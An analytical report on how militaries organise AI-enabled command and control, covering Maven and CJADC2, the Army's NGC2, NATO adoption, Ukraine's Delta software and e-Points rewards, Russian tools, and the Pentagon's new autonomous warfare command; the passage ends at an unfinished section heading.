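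The Pentagon's experiments were more encouraging. About every three months, its AI office brought commands together to try new ways of sharing live data. Central Command reported that tools from one of these events let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. But few people elsewhere heard about such results, so units risked spending time on problems that others had already solved.

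The audit is strong evidence about the organisation, because GAO asked nearly everyone involved and heard much the same complaint. Its evidence about the software is weaker, since the tenfold figure comes from the command that used the tools. GAO recommended a framework for investment, a way to share lessons and a plan for the obstacles that nobody was responsible for. The Pentagon accepted two recommendations and part of the third, but GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026.

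### The Feinberg memo

Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, chose Maven as the central product. In a memo of 9 March 2026 he ordered officials to make it a program of record, meaning a programme with its own budget line and a formal manager, by the end of September. He also called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the strategy for CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

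The memo simplified an awkward division of labour. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, since 2022 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had paid for Maven's licences and managed its text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency managed imagery and the models that recognise objects in it. Feinberg moved oversight of the Maven Smart System to the AI office, and the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate became responsible for deciding whether the system is secure enough to operate. Feinberg also asked for a plan that would consider a single manager for all CJADC2 work, which would partly address GAO's main criticism.

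Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the new status is a useful signal to the services to start organising training and maintenance, which they tend to put off until a system is permanent. But she also thinks Maven grew quickly because it had so little structure, and worries that a formal programme could stifle what made it popular. Future Combat Systems gives some grounds for that worry, although the Army was developing equipment that did not yet exist, whereas Maven already has users who will complain if it gets worse.

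Planned spending on the Maven Smart System has grown along with the Pentagon's ambitions for it. Palantir's first contract for the system, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For fiscal 2027 alone it asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The Pentagon had requested just over $1.4 billion for all CJADC2 activities two years earlier.

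Public reporting does not establish whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, which Feinberg had allowed officials to adjust if a step threatened to disrupt service to troops. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described the program of record as something Pentagon leaders had directed, and did not report that anyone had completed it. By then, the AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order to replace the term "AI" across the government. A source inside the office said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment as Maven's director had become public in August, no longer held the post. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who did, which makes it hard to follow the "clear lines of accountability" Feinberg had promised.

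### Next Generation Command and Control

Maven spread first through large headquarters, which have plenty of computing power and usually a good connection. The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) extends the enterprise model to divisions and the brigades and battalions below them, where units move constantly and radios fail. Soldiers there have traditionally used separate programs for artillery, intelligence and supply. NGC2 is meant to have these functions share data, so that a change in one appears in the others.

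The Army gave prototype contracts to two industry teams in 2025. Anduril's team worked with the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin's team worked with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. In September 2025 the 4th Infantry Division began testing the software in the Ivy Sting exercises, a series of short events that each added functions or units. In the first, soldiers used it to direct live artillery fire. The short cycle let soldiers report a fault and see a new version at the next exercise.

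Directing live fire is a meaningful result, because an error between the observer and the gun can kill the wrong people. But it is far from showing that a division could depend on the software in a war, because the troops were on their home training ground with the developers close by, and no enemy was trying to find their antennas and shell them.

The early prototype had serious security problems. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated it "very high risk". Chiulli warned that the Army could not control which data each user saw, observe what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The lack of control over access is especially worrying in a system that pools a division's data, because one stolen account could expose far more than the artillery plan. The Army replied that the review had worked as intended by finding weaknesses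 early, and that its engineers had since dealt with them. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version. This is a reasonable account of how prototypes improve, but outsiders cannot check it without the later test results.

In October 2026 Anduril won a five-year contract, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, to bring NGC2 to more Army units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). NGC2 runs on Lattice, Anduril's own software.

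Bondar and Mande object that the Army already had a Maven contract and is repeating the Pentagon's fragmentation within its own service. The criticism is only partly fair. A battalion under jamming needs software that runs on a small computer in a vehicle and works with the last data it received, which is a different engineering problem from serving a four-star headquarters. But the two systems still need to exchange data, and the Army has had trouble connecting its systems. In May 2026 it gathered major contractors at Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, a sprint to make their products exchange data through open interfaces, which suggests that the products did not already do so. Army units also told Bondar and Mande that they were still struggling with badly fitting versions of the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that soldiers carry on phones and tablets.

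### NATO's purchase and Britain's web

NATO bought a finished product, a NATO version of Maven, on 25 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The system reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. It had met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs NATO's military operations, and was cleared for classified networks. The American colonel in charge said NATO could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

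That is quick compared with CJADC2, and it supports the case for buying something that already works. The word "technical" is important, though, because NATO commands few forces of its own in peacetime, and its members decide what they send and what data they share. NATO's assistant secretary general for digital matters, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, mentioned common standards and respect for national sovereignty in the same sentence. An alliance commander may therefore have software that can combine every member's drone feeds but receive only some of them.

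Some NATO members may find sharing easier if they buy the same product. Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Using the same product does not guarantee a connection, because Poland and NATO would still have to agree on what information to exchange.

In the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised to deliver a Digital Targeting Web by 2027 and to spend more than £1 billion on it. The web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services, so that a ship or satellite could find a target and a jet, drone or cyber unit could attack it. It has the same aim as CJADC2 on a smaller scale, but with a deadline and a budget that CJADC2 lacked at the start.

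The plan is slightly at odds with advice that the Ministry of Defence had commissioned a year earlier. Lucas and colleagues told the ministry to expect several command systems running in parallel, including simpler ones for units under attack or out of contact. They also warned that it could not buy new command and control off the shelf, and should distrust any technological "silver bullet". NATO's experience suggests that a headquarters can buy a good deal off the shelf. The advice about parallel systems is more convincing, because a web that works only when every part is connected would be least useful during an attack. Britain will therefore need to specify what each unit can still do alone.

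### Targeting software and drone fleets

The main objection to building a force around Maven is that Palantir designed it for a different purpose. Bondar and Mande argue that it provides a common picture of intelligence and targets but does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of uncrewed vehicles in real time. They also argue that it will become harder to adapt as the Pentagon adds functions.

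Their claims about planning are too sweeping. CSIS's explainer lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's functions, and Stanley's demonstration included courses of action. The U.S. Army says Maven is designed to automate tasks that Army staffs used to do on the Command Post Computing Environment, an older headquarters system. According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), Maven also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting by September 2026. This doesn't show that Maven plans well, but it is no longer only a tool for finding targets.

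The objection is much stronger when it comes to directing vehicles. Supporters often cite the war with Iran, in which Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is good evidence that the software can support targeting on a very large scale, but little evidence of how many drones it could direct, because moving a target through a queue and keeping a fleet apart are different tasks. A drone's position is out of date within seconds, and the software has to keep correcting its course for as long as it flies, whereas a target such as a bridge stays in place while it waits in the queue.

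The work also grows faster than the fleet. Twelve drones form 66 pairs that might collide or duplicate tasks, while a thousand form 499,500. Good software can skip pairs that are far apart, since drones 15 km from each other can't collide, but it has to keep working out which ones are close enough to matter. It must also decide what each drone should do if its next instruction never arrives. Publicly described uses of Maven do not include this kind of continuous control over a large fleet of drones from several makers.

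A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a program for sharing information and one for command and control are "fundamentally different things", and was watching whether the Pentagon would turn Maven from the first into the second. Pentagon leaders have at least considered doing so. Earlier in 2026 they floated a new program office that would combine Maven with Edge Data Mesh, another of the AI office's projects, into a new system for CJADC2. Computing power is another constraint. James Mazol, a senior research official, told the conference Harper covered that the Pentagon was short of secure computing and wanted to put some of it in containers near the front.

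Supporters can reasonably reply that Maven does not have to steer anything. A headquarters could use it to decide that the river needs watching and who should watch it, then pass the task to software closer to the drones, such as Lattice. That software would divide the bank, keep the drones apart and carry on if the link to headquarters failed. This is more realistic than one program for everything, and it fits the way the Army is buying NGC2. But it gives up part of the original promise, because the single layer becomes a stack of products from different companies, and the commander's limits have to pass through all of them. Somebody at the brigade would still need to check that the hospital's boundary had reached the drones.

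## Software built from the front line up

Admirers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, think it succeeded where CJADC2 has struggled because it began as a simple digital map. Soldiers know which delays make them miss targets. A developer who removes one of those delays gets users at once, and they soon report the next problem. Someone who designs for the whole force from the start has to guess what hundreds of units need, and may wait years to learn which guesses were wrong.

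### From a map to a set of applications

In 2014 the volunteer group Aerorozvidka was flying reconnaissance drones for Ukrainian troops who were fighting Russian-backed separatists. The drones found targets, but troops relayed their locations to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the targets had often moved by the time the information arrived. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes the group's solution, a shared map called Delta on which users could mark what they had found. The army largely resisted it for years and kept its paper maps. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group, says that after Russia invaded in February 2022 he used Delta in nearly encircled Kyiv to combine intelligence, including tips from civilians who had watched tanks pass their houses. Within days, he says, Ukrainian troops were striking weak points in the Russian advance.

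The developers added applications as problems came up, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Drone crews were competing for radio frequencies, flying overlapping missions and losing their links to friendly jamming, so the developers gave them Mission Control, a spreadsheet-like scheduling tool where crews enter the time, place and purpose of each flight. UA DroneID distinguishes friendly drones from enemy ones, so that troops don't shoot down their own. Delta Tube carries live video, and the owner of each stream decides who may watch it. A messaging service handles encrypted chat and sends alerts when something changes in a chosen area, although CSIS found that technical problems were limiting its use. Vezha, which lets staff watch and analyse many drone feeds together, began as a tool that a territorial defence battalion wrote for itself.

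Delta was built only partly from the bottom up. NATO paid for early work on it, hoping, according to Honchar, to steer Ukraine towards the alliance's way of coordinating forces. The defence ministry took the software over in 2023, and CSIS judges that development then went much faster than it had under the volunteers alone. In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said he had signed a decree to introduce Delta at every level of the armed forces, Janes reported. Front-line units found the problems and sometimes wrote the software, but spreading it across the force took the invasion, the ministry's backing and a decree. An army that relied only on front-line development might get an excellent map that most of its brigades ignored, which is roughly what Ukraine had before 2022.

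### What crews, brigades and headquarters do with it

James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how Delta is used in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. A drone crew streams its video and marks what it finds. Avengers, an image-recognition program, checks the connected feeds and flags probable vehicles. A person then classifies the object only as precisely as the picture allows, perhaps just as "car", and publishes it to a layer of the map. The marker includes an image, a time, a position and the name of the user who reported it, so a strike crew can ask that user whether the target is still moving.

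A brigade uses Delta to keep its units from interfering with one another. Its staff can allocate areas and routes to drone crews and coordinate the flights with jamming and air defence, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions*. A target's record also shows them when it was first spotted, which units have attacked it and how often. In Ukrainian practice, the commander responsible for an area can usually attack a valid target there without asking a distant headquarters.

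Higher headquarters set priorities, boundaries and restrictions. Their analysts compare reports from many units and correct the shared record. Headquarters can redirect effort but don't have to relay every sighting. Permissions differ by level, so a crew and a general see different maps.

A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that firing the first artillery round once took at least 20 minutes after an enemy position was reported, and now takes three to five. These figures are one officer's estimate, and delegated authority probably accounts for some of the gain. A commander who had the same software but insisted on approving every shot would lose much of the time saved.

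Bondar and Mande contrast Delta with software that lets a commander micromanage the entire force, but Delta has since gained tools that would make micromanagement easier. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches Mission Control drone system to digitize battlefield* (2026), defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov promises monthly ratings of drone crews and commanders. The expanded Mission Control also gives commanders a real-time view of all drone crews, according to NextGen Defense. Matei and Reed's *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025) considers Delta compelling evidence for AI-enabled command, but warns that this kind of visibility can tempt senior leaders to closely supervise every tactical decision.

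### The river with Delta

The brigade's three crews enter their flights in Mission Control before dusk. The staff can then see, before anything crosses the river, that a jammer due to switch on at midnight would bring down four of the brigade's own drones. The crews can also stagger their battery changes so that neighbouring stretches don't lose cover at the same time.

At ten past two the truck enters the water. The Avengers program may flag it, but Ukraine's defence ministry says the program identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles visible in the video it processes, so somebody still has to watch the screen. A crew member checks that the vehicle is not the tractor and publishes the sighting. Brigade headquarters and the neighbouring crews can see it at once, well within the five minutes.

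When the truck disappears behind the hospital, the neighbouring crew can message the first crew and agree who will look for it on the far side. Nobody at brigade has to assign the drone if the commander has already allowed crews to leave their own stretches to keep a vehicle in sight. The crew should check the time on the marker as well as its position, because the truck may have moved on.

Like Maven, Delta lets every crew see the hospital on one map, but it is unclear from published descriptions whether it can load the boundary into three makes of drone. Delta helps the people flying the drones coordinate but does little to reduce how many of them are needed.

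### New sensors first, older equipment later

Delta's developers began with modern battlefield inputs such as reconnaissance drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and a chatbot through which civilians report what they see. They connected older military equipment later. In a 2023 demonstration, Delta exchanged data over Link 16, the NATO data link that F-16 fighters use. In July 2024 Ukraine announced a connection to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system for certain howitzers and mortars.

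Bondar and Mande think this was the right order because it is much easier to design software around current sensors and attach older systems afterwards than to rebuild an old system to accept new sensors. The Pentagon has put most of its effort into connecting equipment it already owns, as the U.S. Army did at Operation Jailbreak. In September 2024, by contrast, the Ukrainian navy used Delta to coordinate more than fifty uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land, and on and under water during a NATO-led exercise in Portugal.

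The drawback is that equipment at the back of the queue may wait a long time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) reports that fitting Delta into armoured vehicles was still unresolved when Shmyhal ordered its expansion. Troops would probably get tablets or phones. Kropyva, a separate program first popular with artillery units, shares data with Delta, but CSIS found the two were not fully integrated. The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, therefore exaggerated when he told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta integrates "every single drone, every sensor" and every weapon into one network.

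### Russia's long way round

In the early 2000s, Russia's defence ministry began working towards a single automated system to link headquarters, sensors and weapons, and it wrote extensive technical standards for it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes the version for front-line forces, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, which reportedly appeared in a 2016 exercise and had entered production by 2018. In the field, its data links were unreliable, units could not connect consistently, and it performed poorly under jamming.

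This is good evidence for the bottom-up argument, because CSIS traces many of the failures to how Russia designed its systems. State institutes accustomed to building missiles collected requirements partly on paper questionnaires, and developers often began work without full information about users' needs. But a data link that fails under jamming would also have ruined a program built by volunteers. Delta relies on an internet connection, and Ukraine had Starlink satellite terminals at the front.

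Russian troops improvised with civilian products, planning routes and marking targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted the units that depended on it. In early 2025, a copy of AlpineQuest containing spyware sent soldiers' locations and files to whoever had planted it.

The Glaz/Groza software came out of this improvisation. Its developer is unknown, and CSIS dates it to about 2023. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target in Glaz and clicks once. Glaz sends the coordinates to a colleague's tablet, where Groza calculates the range, direction and elevation for the gun. When the first round lands, the operator clicks on the point of impact and Groza calculates the correction. CSIS reports that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.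 A newer module lets units reserve frequencies and plan drone flights, because Russian crews had been jamming one another, as Ukrainian crews had. The Russian and Ukrainian armies arrived at much the same tool, which suggests that the need was real and that their front-line units were well placed to identify it.

In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in managing drones. CSIS thinks Russia is better at spreading a tool once it works. Russian military academies and drone schools teach the Glaz/Groza software, in one case in a ten-day programme. But Babaiev's *Russia developing new Glaz/Groza system for combat coordination* cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, that soldiers at the front were still using other systems while cadets trained on Glaz/Groza. By August 2025 the software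 was in fairly widespread use.

That month the defence ministry announced Svod, which NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* describes as a protected network that combines reconnaissance feeds, maps and unit status reports. Field trials were due to begin that autumn. Bondar and Mande write that Russia has "effectively shelved" its older system in favour of practical front-line tools, while the longer CSIS study says more cautiously that Moscow no longer prioritises the single architecture. Svod only partly fits a shift towards front-line tools, because it is a ministry project, though with a narrower job than the old system. If it works, that may suggest that a modest scope matters more than who has the idea, but it is too early to tell.

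### Points for verified results

Ukraine also influences what its drone units do without giving them orders. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually called e-Points, a unit earns points for results it can prove and spends them on equipment. The government began trialling the scheme in August 2024.

To claim a strike, a unit uploads at least two videos, typically one from the attack drone and one from a second drone that shows the result. Officials check the footage and credit the points. The unit can then choose from more than 800 products on Brave1 Market, a government website, and order directly from the manufacturer. The state pays and arranges delivery. Points now also reward reconnaissance, supply runs and the evacuation of casualties, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

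The cabinet agrees the value of each target. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that the full list is classified, but officials have disclosed some of the changes. In mid-2025, amid concern that drone crews were not attacking what the military most wanted destroyed, officials raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12 and cut the reward for a tank from 40 to 8 (Low, 2025). Killing a drone pilot earned 25 points, and killing three earned enough to buy 57 small attack drones. The reward for a tank seems to have risen since, because Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* quotes Brave1's director giving 40 points as an example.

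A change in price reaches every unit at once and, like mission command, leaves the method to the crews. But it conveys only a priority, not the purpose of the attack or what the crews must avoid.

More than 400 units have used points to order over 500,000 drones, and in less than a year their orders for all kinds of equipment came to more than 33 billion hryvnias. The scheme's effect on the fighting is harder to establish. UNITED24 Media reported that confirmed kills doubled within a month of an earlier increase in the reward for infantry, from two points to six. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (The Guardian, 2025) cites officials who said that Russian casualties in September 2025 were twice those of the previous October, partly because of the higher reward. But Russia was meanwhile pulling its vehicles back and sending infantry forward in small groups, so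 crews would have seen more soldiers and fewer tanks even if the reward had not changed.

Units' choice of targets is better evidence that rewards influence them. *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026) reprints interviews with Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War and Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. Stepanenko said the scheme encouraged units to attack harder targets, including barracks and trucks more than 100 km behind the front. Zhluktenko said it was "absolutely" changing what soldiers went after. Neither compared units in the scheme with similar units outside it, but crews have an obvious reason to respond because they can use points to buy the drones they need.

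Video evidence has limits as well. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that Ukrainian analysts estimate that drones have destroyed about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggest, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the guns that drones hit.

### When points and objectives conflict

Rewarding units with points they can spend on drones can draw them away from what their commander needs. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, Shevko (2025) describes drone teams that chased armoured vehicles for more points while Russian infantry closed in on Ukrainian positions. Some units kept intelligence from their neighbours. Others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones and left the quiet sectors exposed. Crews that flew drones 10 or 15 km behind the front got no points if no second drone could film the result. Well-equipped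 units earned more points and bought more drones, which increased their advantage. Some units waited months for equipment they had already earned.

Officials responded by changing the rules. Drone commanders argued about the point values at monthly meetings with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, one of which led to a higher reward for infantry targets. Reconnaissance units can now earn points for marking a target that another unit destroys, which gives them a reason to share what they know.

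Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames the remaining problems on a minority of selfish commanders. He told The Guardian that units sometimes receive orders to attack low-value targets and have to carry them out, because the job is to "fulfil the task" and "not chase points". Achilles is among the ten most successful drone regiments, so he has more reason than most to like the scheme. His claim is still plausible, because Ukrainian commanders have kept the power to give orders and because many units in mid-2025 got only about a fifth of their drones through the scheme, which limited the temptation to chase points.

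Better point values would not remove the conflict, because one list for the whole front cannot reflect what one brigade needs on one night. Suppose the crews watch the river until dawn and nothing crosses. The commander has learned what the brigade needed to know, but the crews have no target to report and probably earn few points or none. They would earn far more in a busier sector 30 km away. Points can encourage crews to follow a priority that holds across the front for weeks, but the commander has to order those twelve drones to stay over an empty river.

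### Could another army do the same?

Andreasen thinks the US Army should license Delta now, since no American programme can match four years of testing in a large war. He reports that a Ukrainian force about the size of a platoon stopped a US armoured brigade at an exercise in Germany. Méheut and Konovalova describe a similar result in Estonia in 2025, where Ukrainian drone units devastated NATO formations in simulated attacks. These results should worry NATO armies, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from Delta. The Ukrainian crews also had combat experience and permission to act on what they saw, and Andreasen himself calls the lesson organisational.

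Watling, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubts that NATO should simply adopt Ukrainian practice. Most Ukrainian units are trying to hold ground while wearing down an attacker, whereas NATO's leading forces would have to retake ground. The Ukrainian units that attack most successfully combine drones with artillery, tanks and jamming. Jamming protects the assault troops from enemy drones but also interferes with friendly ones, so unguided artillery becomes more useful during an assault. This is a serious problem for the rule that older equipment can wait, because a NATO army that connected its drones first and its guns years later would get the least help from its software when it attacked. NATO armies also have far more old equipment to connect than Delta's developers had when they started.

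Ukraine accepted security risks that a peacetime ministry would probably refuse. Delta's data is stored on servers abroad, where Russian missiles can't reach it, but using it requires a working connection. Many soldiers used their own phones, and when CSIS studied Delta, installing the protected environment for military apps was voluntary. According to SourceHere's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information*, Delta's promoters thought that exaggerated fears about making data accessible were more dangerous than leaks. That judgement is sensible for the position of a moving truck, which is worthless to a spy an hour later, but poor for the plan of next month's offensive. Andreasen points out that the American habit of putting information on secret networks can shut out the drone crew that needs it, but the AlpineQuest spyware shows the risk of looser security.

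Ukraine's armed forces have not adopted Delta uniformly, even in a war for national survival. When Shmyhal issued the decree, Janes could not say when they would finish integrating Delta, or whether it would become their main command system. A peacetime army would have less pressure to abandon familiar programs and fewer chances to discover what fails. To compensate, Andreasen proposes harsher exercises with decoys, duplicate reports, stolen accounts and an interrupted cloud connection. Units would need local copies of the map to keep fighting, and a way to reconcile them once the connection returned.

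## A separate command for autonomous systems

Delta can show a general every drone along a stretch of front, but the military still has to decide which units the drones belong to. If they belong to the brigades, a general who wants twenty of them elsewhere has to take them from colonels who are using them, whereas putting them in a separate drone organisation means the colonels have to ask for them.

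One argument for gathering drones under one organisation is that more of them can be sent where the enemy attacks. Suppose ten brigades hold a front with twelve drones each, and the enemy attacks two of the brigades. If every brigade keeps its own drones, those two have twelve each while the other 96 watch quiet ground. If every brigade gives six to a central reserve, and the reserve sends all sixty to the two under attack, those two have 36 each. But the other eight brigades are left with six each. On the river, with one in four drones on the ground, each one in the air would then have to watch more than 4 km of bank instead of 2.2 km. The reserve's headquarters also has to pick the right two brigades, and its crews have to arrive in time.

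The other arguments for a separate organisation concern careers and money. Officers who rose by flying fighters or commanding tanks and destroyers run the services, and they may be slow to spend on drones or promote the people who fly them. Supporters therefore want a senior officer whose only job is autonomous systems.

Opponents of a separate command want to spread autonomous systems through existing units, as armies did with radios, because they expect every unit to need them. Creviston, for example, argued against a dedicated service for AI and autonomy.

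### Buying, preparing and directing forces

A "drone command" could do any of three jobs. In the US military, acquisition officials buy equipment, the services recruit, train and equip units (force generation), and the combatant commands direct those units in operations. Since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the US Army's chief of staff has been responsible for producing soldiers but has not commanded them in war.

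Cyber Command depends on the services for trained staff, but cyber is not the top priority of any of them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls*, former congressional staffer Joshua Stiefel blames the command's troubles on force generation. A drone command that only directed operations could have the same problem, since it would have to accept whatever crews the services chose to send.

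One remedy is to create a new service as well as a new command. *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach* (Waterman, 2025) reports that the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed this in 2025. Its Digital Command would take over cyber operations and electronic warfare and help to control the flow of data to autonomous systems. A separate Digital Warfare Corps would supply the people, much as the Space Force does for Space Command. In 2026 the Pentagon and Congress considered less drastic changes, each of which would give a new body a different share of the command's three jobs.

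### From Replicator to Southern Command

The Pentagon first tried to field drones faster without creating a separate command. In August 2023 it launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Replicator sped up existing programmes but commanded no forces, and after two years it had delivered only hundreds of systems. In 2025 the Pentagon dissolved it and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

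DAWG tests AI, uncrewed vehicles and orchestration software for the rest of the force. MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub-unified command* reports that the Pentagon asked Congress to raise DAWG's budget from $225.9 million to more than $54 billion in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* reports that total planned spending on uncrewed systems and defences against them was roughly $74 billion, including $16.9 billion to buy vehicles and $13.5 billion for a network to keep them supplied.

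Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) notes that the funding requested for DAWG depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Even with the money, DAWG, which had managed a few hundred million dollars, would have struggled to spend $54 billion well in a year.

In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, who heads US forces in Central and South America and the Caribbean, ordered the creation of the first new command, a regional autonomous warfare command within Southern Command. It will use uncrewed and autonomous vehicles to fight drug cartels and respond to natural disasters, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Donovan planned to work with the services and DAWG to identify the expertise and equipment it needed. He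 announced no separate buying power for it.

The command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised Congress on 29 April was to be "sub-unified", meaning a permanent joint headquarters inside a combatant command, such as US Forces Korea within Indo-Pacific Command. It was unclear at first whether Hegseth meant Donovan's new organisation. Inside Government Contracts doubted it because the budget request was far too large for one region. It suggested that Southern Command might be a test of how a bigger drone headquarters would work with regional commanders.

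### The Senate's proposal and the portfolio manager

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, a full combatant command under a four-star officer. The committee's summary describes the bill as "permitting" the Pentagon to establish the command, and Senator Tim Kaine also stressed that it was optional, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, however, calls the proposal a mandate.

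The bill gave the new command responsibility for force generation, joint training and doctrine, and for "operational employment through other combatant commands". In practice, the command would prepare drone units, and regional commanders would normally use them. It would also have limited power to buy directly from the commercial market. Novelly reports that the services would later take over force generation. A congressional staffer told Inside Unmanned Systems that Pentagon officials had long disagreed over whether to have a permanent command or to centralise authority only while the technology was young.

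Hegseth took a different course on 29 June with a memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). It created a single manager, reporting to the deputy secretary, for most uncrewed systems. The manager covers drones of up to about 600 kg, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, swarming software and defences against drones. Hegseth also put DAWG under the manager's oversight. The largest programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, stayed outside the manager's remit.

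Within that portfolio, the manager can change the services' budget submissions, set joint technical standards, decide when a system is ready for mass production and stop anyone from fielding it. But Hegseth wrote that the manager's authority over other organisations' staff does not cover the use of forces in operations. The manager could help the brigade on the river a great deal by requiring all three makes of drone to accept the same control messages, but could not move any of them along the bank.

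Much of what the Senate wanted from a new command was faster buying, which the portfolio manager could provide without one. Inside Unmanned Systems points out that the memo therefore gave the Pentagon a reason to decline the Senate's offer. By early August Hegseth had not named a portfolio manager. He nevertheless announced a new command eight weeks later.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, in a speech at Quantico in Virginia on 30 September. It would be the twelfth US combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth said that Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

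A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth chose Owen West, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to run it, with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who had developed uncrewed systems for special operations. Both report directly to Hegseth. They are to try out what he calls "warfighting acquisition", in which operators work with companies in short cycles and units near the front get more say over money (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

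Ukraine already does something similar through e-Points and its online market, without having to take drones away from ordinary brigades. Giving units more choice over equipment may be a good idea, but it is only a weak argument for a new combatant command.

Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have "service-like authorities". The services' usual powers include preparing a budget, buying equipment and training people, but he has not published a list of the powers he wants the command to have. The services will keep at least some control over careers, because he told each military department to create its own specialisms in robotics. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command, a headquarters that provides its own people and units to the joint commander. A soldier who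 operates ground robots for AutoWarCom would presumably still wear an Army uniform and depend on the Army for promotion.

West and Strasiser set the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November, reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
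| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying and service-like powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin part of its work |

The memo also gives the command's approved mission, which is mainly to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces. It does not make clear whether the four-star commander would direct those forces in battle or hand them to regional commanders. The command's role also overlaps with that of the portfolio manager, whom Hegseth had given authority over most of the same equipment only three months before the speech. Two powerful buyers could easily send the services conflicting instructions.

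### Permission and money from Congress

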